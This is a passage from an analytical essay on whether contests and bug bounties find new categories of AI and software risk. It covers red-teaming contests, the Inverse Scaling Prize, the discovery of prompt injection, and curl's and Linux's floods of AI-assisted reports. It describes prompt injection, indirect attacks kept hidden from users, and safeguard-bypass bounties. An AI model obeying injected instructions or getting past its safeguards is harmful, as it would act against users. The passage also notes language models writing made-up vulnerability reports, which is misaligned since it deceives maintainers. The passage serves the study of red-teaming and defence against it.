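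The entries that their makers have described suggest that the contest produced good research within known categories. One winning team, from the company Holistic AI and University College London, found failures that appear only when a model works as an agent. Holistic AI (2025) reports that in one test an attack succeeded 67% of the time against the agent and never against the model alone. The company sells AI oversight software, so it has an interest in the result. If the figures hold up, developers need to test agents separately, which is one of the marks of a new category. But the Gray Swan contest had been testing agents five months earlier, so testing them was not new.

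In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, Nils Durner, who presented his own entry at the closing workshop, describes another project as his favourite. The project got past the model's safeguards with a technique from a family that the Gray Swan organisers had described in July 2025. The team also examined the model's internal activity to explain why the technique worked, and found that it worked on another OpenAI model too. This gave the judges reason to credit the project for methodological insight, even though the type of technique was already known.

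### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize, an earlier contest, was the clearest search for types of failure. Language models generally improve as their makers train them with more data and computing power, a pattern called scaling. By 2022, researchers had found a few tasks on which larger models did worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. The contest offered money for more of these tasks. Its organisers wanted to know whether training models to predict text was producing undesirable behaviours that would grow stronger with size.

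Entrants to the contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) had to submit at least 300 test examples with correct answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and graphs of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. The organisers then ran the task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win with a quirk of one family of models. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions to guard against cheating, because a quiz with its true and false answers swapped would also look like inverse scaling. On the winning tasks, people agreed with the entrants' answers at least 98% of the time.

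These requirements ruled out the kind of entries that overwhelmed the DEF CON panel in 2024. Entrants could not win with a single shocking answer, because they had to show a pattern across hundreds of examples and several models. The organisers specified a symptom they could measure, but left entrants to choose the subject of the task and find what produced the symptom.

The contest ran in two rounds, and first-round entrants could use the organisers' feedback to improve their work for the second. It drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers had also offered five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000, but judged that no submission deserved them. They paid out $55,000 of an advertised maximum of $250,000.

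McKenzie and colleagues sorted the 11 winning tasks by likely cause:

- In four tasks, the model preferred what it had memorised to what the prompt told it. For example, told to treat π as 462, larger models were more likely to go on using the usual value.
- In one, it seemed to imitate faulty reasoning in its training text. The task was to infer from "if P then Q" and "not Q" that P is false.
- In four, it solved an easier problem that resembled the real one, such as answering a question as if the word "not" were missing.
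- In two, correct examples in the prompt misled it. In one of these tasks, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses to explain inverse scaling, the model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking. In all the examples, good bets win and bad bets lose. The model then sees a good bet that lost, or a bad one that won, and judges it by the result.

The organisers grouped the entrants' tasks into four categories by cause of failure, and no entrant could have seen these categories from a single submission. Only one of the 11 winning tasks had a cause that no other winner shared, so the Good-Turing formula gives about a 9% chance that another winning task would have had a new cause. This estimate is very rough because there were so few tasks, the judges had selected them, and the organisers drew up the causes after seeing them. McKenzie and colleagues could also fit examples from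 other researchers' work into the same four causes, which is better evidence that the list was reasonably complete.

The causes improved understanding of how models fail, but they are weaker candidates for risk categories because errors such as rounding a number incorrectly are not catastrophic. The first cause comes closest to a serious danger, because a model that relies on its memory more than its instructions might fail to act on a correction or a warning. The contest showed that this tendency existed, but not how it could lead to serious harm.

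Some of the trends also reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the 11 tasks on still larger models and found that performance on six of them fell and then recovered as models grew. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend flat or U-shaped on every task that had shown inverse scaling. On one task, models first became better at resisting injected instructions as they grew, and then became worse.

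The original findings were correct for the smaller models, but the reversals show that a failure type can belong to one generation of models. A contest can test only the models that exist when it runs. The broader phenomenon has outlasted many of the examples. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models do worse when they spend longer reasoning. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 benchmark problems on which larger models underperform smaller ones, between 4% and 11% of each benchmark.

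### Prompt injection needed no contest

Outsiders identified one of the most important new categories of AI failure in these years without being offered a prize. In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples in which a user's text made GPT-3 ignore its developer's instructions and follow the user's. Within days the programmer Simon Willison named the problem in a blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took the name from SQL injection, an old security flaw in which a database runs a user's text as a command. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other models, still cites the post.

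Prompt injection meets most of the conditions for a new risk category. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could reproduce it, and it became serious once developers gave models access to email, files and payments. It also needed its own safeguard. A filter for dangerous content would not normally block a sentence asking an assistant to forward a document, because the wording is harmless and the danger depends on who wrote it.

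The risk's novelty is less certain. Preamble, a security company, later said that it had privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022. If so, OpenAI already knew about the risk when it became public in September, so the risk was unlisted more than it was unforeseen. Willison named the weakness and explained why it was a general problem, so that other people could recognise their own examples of it.

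The people who discovered prompt injection already had the access to the model, the audience and the credit for being first that a contest would have given them. A danger that takes months to demonstrate, or that only a hospital pharmacist would notice, might not surface in the same way. People also remember prompt injection because its discovery succeeded, and nobody can count the risk categories that outsiders noticed but never posted about.

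Contests took up prompt injection only after it had a name. Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize won with a task based on it, and by August 2023 DEF CON's organisers could print a handout of known techniques. Prompt injection then appeared among the winning entries to the Preparedness Challenge, more than a year after Willison's post. The contests added measurements that the first reports lacked, such as the reversal in larger models and the 27% success rate of indirect attacks.

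### What contests and bounties pay for in 2026

Much of the prize money in 2026 has gone to known failures, especially prompt injection. Gray Swan's next large contest drew 464 people and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, according to Dziemian's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) counts over 8,000 successful attacks across 41 fixed scenarios. The contest added a requirement that attackers keep the user from noticing, but the organisers had thought of this themselves and written it into the rules before anybody entered.

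The format has since become routine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in April, June, July and August, and describes a three-week public bounty on the same type of attack against agents in commercial use. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for new ways to get past the safeguards of leading models. NIST, the US standards agency, values such competitions for assessing how secure current systems are under attack, and they do this well.

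Developers can increasingly use software instead of a crowd to find examples of a failure they already have in mind. The attacking model in *GPT-Red* had some success against every model it trained on. But people still write the instructions that determine where an automated attacker looks, as Feffer and colleagues point out. Human entrants probably have more to add when they can choose which failure to look for.

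Most bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for reports, also specify which failure to look for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biology questions it was supposed to refuse. Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI raised the top payment for an exceptional critical finding in its main bug bounty to $172,000. That is slightly more than the whole prize pool of the 2025 Gray Swan contest.

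OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is more open to unexpected failures. OpenAI (2026) launched it in March for harms that do not count as ordinary security flaws. Its listed categories include prompt injection that works at least half the time, but it also accepts reports of other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the reporter can show plausible and material harm. The company may also pay for flaws outside the listed categories, case by case.

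That last clause comes close to an open call for new categories and, unlike the Preparedness Challenge, has no closing date. But its conditions are demanding. The flaw must lead directly to harm for users, and there must be "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A bounty team needs something it can fix, but people often discover new categories before anyone knows how to fix them. Prompt injection might not have qualified in September 2022 because nobody had a discrete fix for it then, and every model tested in Gray Swan's 2026 results was still vulnerable to it.

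## Experiments that paid people to find a classifier's confident mistakes

OpenAI's judges in 2025 had to decide for themselves how new each reported failure was. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost of New York University describe a more mechanical rule, which paid members of the public according to how badly a classifier had got something wrong. The classifier, a program that sorts items into types, was meant to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech or pornography. The researchers arrived at this rule after trying several designs that worked less well.

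### Why checking the doubtful cases misses the worst ones

When a bank's software misses a fraudulent payment, the bank eventually finds out because the customer complains. But a classifier's makers will usually never hear about a hateful page it passed as harmless, so they have to search for such errors.

Checking random pages is a slow way to find hate speech that a classifier has missed, because hate speech makes up less than 0.1% of web pages. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. A checker would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier had passed, and would also see some 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged. Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, reports that online workers doing similar work could sort 2,500 sites an hour for $12. At that rate, finding the one missed hateful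 page would cost about $96.

Reviewers usually save time by checking only the pages on which the classifier is least sure. This finds more errors per page checked, but it misses unknown unknowns, which occur only on pages where the classifier is confident. Attenberg and colleagues mention real pages expressing hatred of dwarves. If the only hatred in the training pages was racial, a classifier might rate such a page as almost certainly harmless, so no one would check it, even with a bigger budget for checking doubtful pages.

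Asking people for examples doesn't solve the problem either, unless they are rewarded for variety. Ipeirotis had already asked workers to search the web for pages of a given type. Eventually they sent in pages much like those he already had, and the classifier stopped improving. It still did very well in tests because the test pages came from the same narrow collection.

### Four versions of the payment

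In the first version of Beat the Machine, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, submitted addresses of web pages they thought the classifier would get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each real error. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, decided what each page contained. That took from a few minutes to a few hours, and until then the workers didn't know whether they were doing well.

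The second version showed workers the classifier's verdict immediately. A worker who disagreed with it could submit the page and collect provisional points, which turned into money if a judge agreed. This made the game playable, but workers soon noticed that the easiest errors to find were harmless pages flagged as hateful. The researchers received many of these and few of the dangerous errors they wanted. Some workers also cheated by submitting random addresses and claiming each time that the classifier was wrong, hoping a judge would agree.

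So the researchers split the job into two tasks. In one, workers looked only for offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless, and in the other, only for harmless pages it had labeled offensive. In the first task, the system could now reject a page that the classifier had clearly marked as offensive without sending it to a judge. This dealt with the flood of submissions and removed one of the easier ways to cheat.

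Workers still earned the same bonus whether the classifier was unsure of its wrong answer or confident in it. In the fourth version, the bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents when it was close to 100% sure and proportionally less at lower levels, such as 75%. The highest bonuses therefore went to pages that a check of doubtful cases would have skipped. Workers also got a small bonus for pages that the classifier had judged correctly but without much confidence.

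### What the workers found

For comparison, the researchers had students check a stratified sample, with the same number of pages from each band of the classifier's confidence scores. This method finds more errors than purely random sampling. In the hate speech test, the students found errors in 9% of the pages, compared with 27% of the workers' submissions. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%.

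These percentages somewhat overstate how well the workers did, because workers saw the classifier's rating before submitting and could drop pages it had got right, while the students had to check whatever came up. The severity of the errors is better evidence. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, or 6 or 7 of every 100 submissions, the classifier had rated an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most of the errors that students found were near misses.

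Even very confident errors may be unrelated to one another, in which case they don't form a category. To check, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier using only pages on which workers had beaten the old one, and tested it on other such pages that they had held back. The new classifier did well, so the errors must have had patterns in common that it could learn. It did badly on the errors from the stratified sample, and a classifier trained on those did badly on the workers' errors. The workers had evidently found kinds of error that the sampling had missed.

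This is the closest these experiments come to showing that a paid crowd can find categories, but it doesn't show how many the crowd found. Repetition might also explain part of the result, because fifty pages from one hole in the classifier would look like a very coherent group. Ipeirotis reported that once workers had found a hole they kept probing it, and gave multilingual pornography as an example.

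Ipeirotis's solution was to pay for novelty as well as severity. A confident error would earn the top rate only if the researchers could not have predicted it, and a medium rate if they could. Since the errors followed patterns, software could learn to recognise repeats. This is a good way to discourage redundant entries because nobody has to judge whether an entry is interesting, but he described only the reward structure and gave no separate results for it.

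The researchers had more trouble using the errors they found, because they could not add them to the existing classifier's training without making it worse overall. They did at least know where the classifier was likely to fail.

### Google's CATS4ML challenge

Google ran a similar search for image classifiers, open to researchers and developers worldwide until the end of April 2021. According to *CATS4ML* (2021), the organisers' guide for entrants, participants looked for wrong labels among 1.3 million photographs labelled by software. They scored points for each image on which human raters disagreed with the software's label. Aroyo and Paritosh wanted ordinary photographs that people could interpret reliably, and ruled out images altered to fool a computer.

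*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports that only ten people submitted anything. They entered 13,683 valid pairs of an image and a label, but about 22% were exact repeats, leaving 10,668 distinct pairs. Entrants could choose among 23 labels, including "muffin", "nurse" and "Thanksgiving", but a quarter of the distinct pairs were for "bird".

Two specialists on the research team then studied about 2,000 of the entries and listed seven reasons for the errors. Paid raters labeled a larger set with these reasons or "other". The table counts a reason for an error if at least a quarter of the raters chose it, so one error can appear in several rows or in none.

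| Reason for the error | Fooled at least one of six models (4,671 pairs) | Fooled all six (710 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual depiction of the object | 1,768 | 234 |
| Misleading background | 1,294 | 212 |
| Looks like something else, as a bat looks like a bird | 1,083 | 389 |
| Other | 1,035 | 125 |
| Ambiguous label | 117 | 26 |
| Artistic depiction | 59 | 15 |
| Poor image quality | 45 | 10 |
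| Object outside its usual setting | 12 | 0 |

As in the Inverse Scaling Prize, entrants supplied the examples and the organisers supplied the categories. The categories are useful because a model misled by backgrounds needs different training pictures from one that confuses bats with birds, but they are not very surprising. The most interesting row may be "other", which would include any kind of failure that the two specialists had not thought of. It holds more than four times as many errors as the four smallest named reasons together.

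*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* (Paritosh, 2021) describes a "black-swan" benchmark built from the challenge's entries so that other developers could test their models on them.

### What work since 2025 has added

All these classifiers are now obsolete, but a model's uncertainty is still a poor guide to its errors. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions that depended on a definition the model had not received. The experiment used three measures of uncertainty, including the model's stated confidence and disagreement among ten attempts at the same question. Given one wrong answer and one right one, each measure identified the wrong one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Confidence became a good warning of errors once a model had the definition, so it was least useful when the model lacked information it needed. Asking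 models to check their own work is also unreliable. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how often models fail to correct mistakes in their own output that they could correct elsewhere, and this "blind spot" averaged 64.5%.

The larger change is in who searches. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) was an intermediate step. Software derived simple rules that approximated a classifier's confident decisions, then workers saw a rule and tried to invent a case that broke it. This method found unknown unknowns more efficiently than earlier methods on three datasets.

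Software can now write the test cases too. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses one language model to question another. It switches between exploring new topics and trying variations on failures it has already found, to avoid repeatedly exploiting one weakness as Ipeirotis's workers did. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, existing benchmarks and ProbeLLM each produced about 240 failures that fell into groups. The benchmark failures formed 4 groups and ProbeLLM's formed 19. The number of groups depends on how finely one draws them, as it does for contest entries, but the number of failures was about equal, so the difference isn't just a matter of more testing.

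A second system, described in *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), improves on the 2011 test of coherence by checking errors against new tasks. When an AI agent fails, the system proposes a cause and builds new tasks that keep the suspected cause and change the rest. If an agent did an analysis but never saved the report, for example, the next task might be a database query that also requires a saved file. The system attributes the error to the agent if it recurs in at least two thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks. This guards against a case where fifty submissions exploiting the same weakness make past errors look coherent, because those submissions could not cause an agent to fail a task it had never seen.

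ProbeAgent sorted 1,244 failures into 536 descriptions, an average of just over two failures each. These descriptions are far too narrow to use for counting risk categories. For example, one covers agents that plan an action but never take it, and another covers agents that keep researching but never create the requested file. A single check that the work exists might catch both.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence of finding things experts had not written down. A language model read 30 job, loan or university applications and guessed which features might sway a decision. Software then made two versions of each application, differing in one feature, and compared the decisions across up to 2,500 applications. Tests on seven models found biases that earlier researchers had identified by hand, such as gender and race, and others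 that they had not, such as Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing. The effects were small. QwQ-32B, for example, was 4 percentage points more likely to offer an interview when the application showed better Spanish.

No person had to suggest Spanish fluency, so part of a crowd's job was automated. But people still decided what kind of failure to look for, as they do with automated attackers. It had to be a feature that changes the model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasons.

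### Who can check the answer

Beat the Machine could pay by the size of the error because a trusted person could open the page and see what was on it. Deciding the right answer was sometimes hard, even for photographs. In CATS4ML, fewer than two thirds of the raters agreed on any one answer for 38.5% of the distinct entries, since people differ over whether, for example, a roast chicken or a team mascot is a bird. When Parrish and colleagues asked whether the machine was right, instead of whether the label fitted, the overall verdict changed for 35.8% of the pairs rated both ways.

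AI judges have not removed the difficulty. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six leading models could find the step where an agent's work went wrong. On long software tasks, the best model identified the exact step 26.8% of the time, and every model either missed failures or flagged correct work. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that when developers keep correcting a model with the same imperfect checker, the errors it cannot detect remain after the others are gone. A contest that keeps the same judges could likewise keep missing ideas they don't recognise.

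The organiser of an idea contest can't check an imagined catastrophe by opening a page, and has no confidence score to base the bonus on unless experts have said in advance how unlikely they think the danger is. The organiser could pay entrants for changing the experts' minds, but that would reward persuasive false alarms as well as real discoveries.

Ipeirotis faced a milder form of the problem after publishing a longer version of the work in the *Journal of Data and Information Quality* in 2015. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, he described a system for detecting misconduct in financial institutions. He wanted examples that nobody had yet caught or might anticipate, so he asked independent financial analysts with long experience in the field to supply them.

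## Software bug bounties

Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, began paying outsiders to find security flaws in its software in 1995 (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*). By 2016 even the Pentagon had a bug bounty. A bounty resembles an idea contest that never closes, except that a judge can usually test a doubtful report by running the software. Because bounties have run for so long and have such good public records, they provide far more evidence than any idea contest about what a crowd finds and how often two people find the same thing.

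### How a bounty works

The organisation first publishes a scope, which lists the products people may attack, the kinds of flaw the organisation will pay for, and what testers must not do, such as opening other customers' files. Somebody who finds a flaw sends a private report, often through a platform such as HackerOne, explaining the flaw and how to reproduce it. The report then goes through triage, a first check for validity, importance and duplication. If it passes, the organisation fixes the flaw, pays according to its severity, and usually publishes an account with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

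Triage is easiest to see at curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. Phones, cars and televisions contain it, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion in *The pressure*, a post on his blog daniel.haxx.se. In September 2025 curl was getting three or four security reports a week. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how a team of seven experienced maintainers handled them. A maintainer usually replied within an hour, but deciding whether a report was right could take several people several days. The team quickly dismissed most reports and moved ordinary bugs to a public list. For the small fraction that described real vulnerabilities, they worked with the reporter to determine the severity and develop a first fix.

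Most bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw. A second report gives the organisation nothing more to fix, and paying for it would encourage people to copy their friends' reports. But the rule rewards speed, so someone who suspects a flaw has good reason to report it before checking it thoroughly, and to tell nobody else. Because reports are private, a participant can also spend a week on a flaw that somebody else reported on the first day.

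### Whether a bigger crowd finds more kinds of flaw

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, collected the payments made by 35 public programmes on HackerOne up to February 2016. A typical programme had a burst of discoveries within weeks of its launch, and then the rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. With t in weeks, the rate falls to about 40% of the first week's by week ten and about a fifth after a year. Not every programme followed this curve, and Twitter's rate hardly fell at all.

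Their model of a single hunter is simple. Each find leaves the hunter with a fixed fraction, β, of the previous chance of making another:

chance of the next find = β × chance of the last one, with β less than 1

Suppose the first find is certain and β, the chance that each find leads to another, is 0.8. The chance of reaching a second find is 80%, a third 64%, and so on. These chances, including the first, add up to five, so the hunter can expect about five finds, however long the search goes on. Later finds pay more on average, but the payments don't rise fast enough to offset the falling odds, so hunters move to newly launched programmes.

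An organiser who wants to find more flaws therefore needs new people. Maillart and colleagues found that the number of flaws discovered grew more than proportionally with the number of researchers taking part. They see this as support for an older theory that each tester has different skills and habits, and so tests the software under conditions that nobody else has tried. The causation may also run partly the other way, since a programme where flaws are easy to find will attract more researchers.

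*An Exploratory Study of White Hat Behaviors in a Web Vulnerability Disclosure Program* (Zhao, Grossklags and Chen, 2014) examined both the number and the types of flaws reported to Wooyun, a Chinese platform for disclosing flaws in websites. Over three and a half years, 3,254 people filed 16,446 reports. More participants found more flaws and more types of flaw, but the types were familiar ones, such as SQL injection. A larger crowd covered more of the known types, which is useful but very different from discovering new ones.

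*On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, WEIS 2021) is the most detailed comparison of outsiders with insiders. It covers security reports from 2008 to early 2021 on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The researchers sorted the reporters by email address and checked the unclear cases by hand. Outsiders filed 9,537 valid reports, Google's staff 4,127 and its automated tools 7,505.

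Outsiders reported different kinds of flaws. A larger share of their reports concerned the user interface, and a smaller share concerned flaws of high or critical severity. Most of them tested the version of the browser that the public uses, which might have explained the difference, but the difference remained when the researchers compared only the flaws affecting that version. Errors in handling the limits of a block of memory made up 43% of the staff's reports, 30% of the automated tools' and 22% of the outsiders'.

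This is good evidence that a bounty finds flaws an in-house team would be slower to find. It is much weaker evidence that bounties find new types of flaw, because the researchers took their types from an existing public catalogue of software weaknesses. They could look up a flaw's type only through its CVE number. Just 3,166 of the 21,169 valid reports had one, and those reports covered 67 types. If an outsider had discovered a type missing from the catalogue, the data would have shown it under the nearest existing heading or with no type.

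Attackers tended to exploit different types of flaws from those either group reported. The researchers identified 170 flaws that attackers had exploited before a fix was available or while one was on its way. Among the 31 with a recorded type, the most common was an error in managing resources such as memory, while the most common in the outsiders' other reports was an error in memory limits. The small sample makes this weak evidence, but it suggests that a bounty can attract many new people who still look for different flaws from the ones attackers exploit.

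Sivagnanam and colleagues also counted how often people found the same flaw. Around 10% of the 17,826 distinct flaws were reported more than once, leaving about 16,000 reported only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report describes a new flaw is therefore about 16,000/21,169, or 76%. This estimate is too high, because Google fixed half of all flaws within eight days and nobody can rediscover a fixed flaw. Even so, after twelve years the supply of individual flaws was far from exhausted, although the number of types of flaw is tiny by comparison.

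Atefi and colleagues later extended the data to September 2022 and added Firefox. Duplicates made up 15% of the valid Chromium reports and 21% of the Firefox ones. These figures predate the changes AI tools brought to bug hunting, so they are a useful baseline for later figures.

### Dependency confusion

Bounties have paid for at least one discovery that looks like a new category of risk. The security researcher Alex Birsan described it in *Dependency Confusion* in February 2021. Companies build software from ready-made components, some private and some from public collections that anyone can add to. Birsan showed that if a public component had the same name as a company's private one, the company's systems might fetch the public one by mistake. He demonstrated the problem at more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft, and earned over $130,000.

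The discovery does well on the five-part test. Birsan had shown that it worked, and the harm could be serious because a stranger's code would run inside the company. Security teams already watched for harmful components with misspelled versions of popular names, but checking the spelling doesn't help when the name is correct. Companies needed a separate safeguard, specifying in advance where each private component may come from. Microsoft published guidance straight away. Novelty is the least certain part, since some programmers had probably noticed that particular tools behaved this way. If so, Birsan's contribution was recognizing that the problem was general, much as Willison did with prompt injection.

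No company had asked for this kind of flaw, but they had promised money to anyone who could run unauthorised code on their systems by any method. A bounty that defines its prizes by the harm, instead of listing methods, can reward a method nobody has thought of. Birsan also benefited because many companies each paid him for one instance of the flaw, and together the payments rewarded him for finding the category. An idea contest has a single organiser, who would have to recognise the category and reward it in a single payment.

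One success doesn't show how often bounties uncover new categories. Nobody seems to have counted the new categories among bounty reports, and the three studies could not have detected them.

### The end of payment at curl

curl started paying for reports in April 2019, with money from a project called the Internet Bug Bounty. By the time it stopped, it had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000, upwards of $1,100 for each. In the earlier years, more than 15% of the reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%.

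Stenberg blamed people who sent in whatever a language model had written. One example in his slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), named a function that does not exist, described a crash that does not happen, and included an invented debugging session. Such a report is easy to produce, but an expert may need hours to disprove it. Stenberg also thought human reporters had got worse, with more of them trying to exaggerate the importance of what they had found instead of helping to fix it.

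curl stopped paying on 31 January 2026 in the hope that fewer people would send made-up reports. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem. His own evidence complicates this, because HackerOne's figures showed no similar rise at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails. Payment may have been necessary for the flood, but it can't have been enough to cause it, and Stenberg left open why curl had suffered more than the others.

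Reports dropped off at first, then came back in a different form from March. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), also on daniel.haxx.se, states that in April curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, with 15–16% of them confirmed. With twice the volume and three times the confirmation rate, curl was receiving at least six times as many reports of real vulnerabilities in the same period, and it paid nothing for them.

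Stenberg credits better AI tools. Almost every report now involved AI, but the flaws the tools reported were now mostly real. Ending payments could also have helped by driving away people who only wanted money, and a single project's experience can't separate the two causes. But when Stenberg asked around, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, which has a bounty, told him they were seeing the same change. The poll was informal, but the responses fit his explanation better than the end of payments.

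Good reports were harder to handle than bad ones. Maintainers can reject an invented flaw, but they have to understand a real one, fix it, find out when it first appeared and write an advisory. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. Scanning one business application with AI cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers check them, at half an hour each, would cost $128,000, not including the cost of fixes.

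In late October curl received about ten reports a day for a week, according to Stenberg's newsletter *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the project responded by requiring people, from 26 October, to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Only high and critical ones stay private. More than 90% of recent reports were below high severity. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help to assess reports and check fixes, and he accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws.

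The invented reports have not returned. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that they had practically disappeared by spring, and that all of the hundreds of reports in the preceding few months had involved AI to some extent. AI models still have trouble distinguishing vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. In November, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five of them (11%) and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last got the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described.

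That 11% is not strictly comparable with the earlier figures, because curl has deliberately raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. The share of reports confirmed depends on that standard as well as on the quality of the reports.

How people now search also affects whether they find new kinds of flaw. When curl announces a set of vulnerabilities with their fixes, Stenberg says, many researchers immediately feed them to AI models to look for similar mistakes. This is an efficient way to find more flaws of a known type. Other reports come from models trying odd combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens. Those flaws may be new, but many depend on a sequence that no real program would use, so they fail the seriousness part of the five-part test.

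### Duplicate reports on the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has had similar trouble, the worst of it from duplicate reports. The project's private security list received two or three reports a week around 2024 and five to ten a day by March 2026, according to figures from the maintainer Willy Tarreau in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* (2026). Most of the reports were sound. But GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complaining in May of "enormous duplication" because different people were finding the same things. They were using the same tools on the same code. Maintainers spent their time forwarding messages or telling people that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier.

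The kernel project itself doesn't pay for reports, and curl had stopped paying by the time it too began receiving many good reports. So a race for prize money can't be the main cause of the duplicates. When searching takes little effort, people will apparently do it for the credit, or because they can.

Private reporting makes duplication worse. Someone who finds a flaw can check a public list and, if the flaw is already there, drop it or add to the existing discussion. On a private list only the maintainers can see the overlap, so every reporter writes up the flaw in full and the maintainers read every version. Reports are also secret during the period when a repeat is most likely. The curve that Sivagnanam and colleagues fitted to the Chromium data puts the chance that somebody would rediscover an unpatched flaw at about 2% on the first day after the original report and under 0.2% on the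 tenth. The gap between reports can be even shorter when researchers use AI tools. *Security bugs*, a guide in the Linux kernel documentation, warns that bugs found with AI appear "simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day".

Secrecy is supposed to give maintainers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. If several strangers have found the flaw in one day with tools that anyone can use, an attacker has probably found it too. Torvalds wrote in May that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". From then on, the guide told reporters to treat such bugs as public.

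Torvalds merged a fuller version of the rules in late November. According to *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), anyone who finds a bug with AI must now split the report in two. They send the fix and a description of the bug, without details of how to exploit it, to the public lists, where the next person to find the bug can see them. They send the full report and the reproducer (the code that triggers the bug) privately to the maintainers, with a pointer to the public fix. The private security list remains for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and threaten many users.

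*Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) says that a newcomer must send one report and wait until someone confirms that it is in good shape before sending more. That lets a maintainer correct a mistake once instead of twenty times. Reporters who don't answer questions within seven days will probably have their reports dropped.

Under these rules, two people can still find the same bug, but the second can learn of the overlap before writing to anyone. The rules also call for a fix, which is more useful to the maintainers than another description. They are only days old, so there is no evidence yet about how well they work.

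Also in late November, Greg Kroah-Hartman, another leading maintainer, chose a cruder solution and deleted a driver (the code that lets Linux work with a particular kind of hardware). According to his note, which opennet.dev's *Latest Linux kernel releases* (2026) reproduces, nobody used the driver, but language models kept looking for security bugs in it. The many reports about this code had shown only that models could easily find fault with it.

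The pressure from AI-prompted patches may be easing. In November, Torvalds wondered whether they had peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). But patches are proposed code changes, not vulnerability reports. In October, Stenberg said he expected no decrease in reports to curl for at least several months.

### When entrants share the same tools

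The older studies supported recruiting as many participants as possible, because each new person searched a little differently. That reasoning is weaker when the new participants all run the same model on the same material. A hundred of them may find no more than one would, but someone still has to read all their reports.

An idea contest would face the same difficulty, and the Good-Turing estimate would hide it. Suppose 500 people each send one idea. Of these, 450 ask the same AI model and submit its most common suggestions, which amount to ten ideas, each repeated many times. The other 50 work without it, and 30 of them send an idea that nobody else sends. The estimate for the whole contest is 30/500, or 6%, and the organiser might conclude that the crowd has almost run out of ideas. But the estimate for the 50 who worked independently is 30/50, so the next person like them has about a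 60% chance of sending a new idea.

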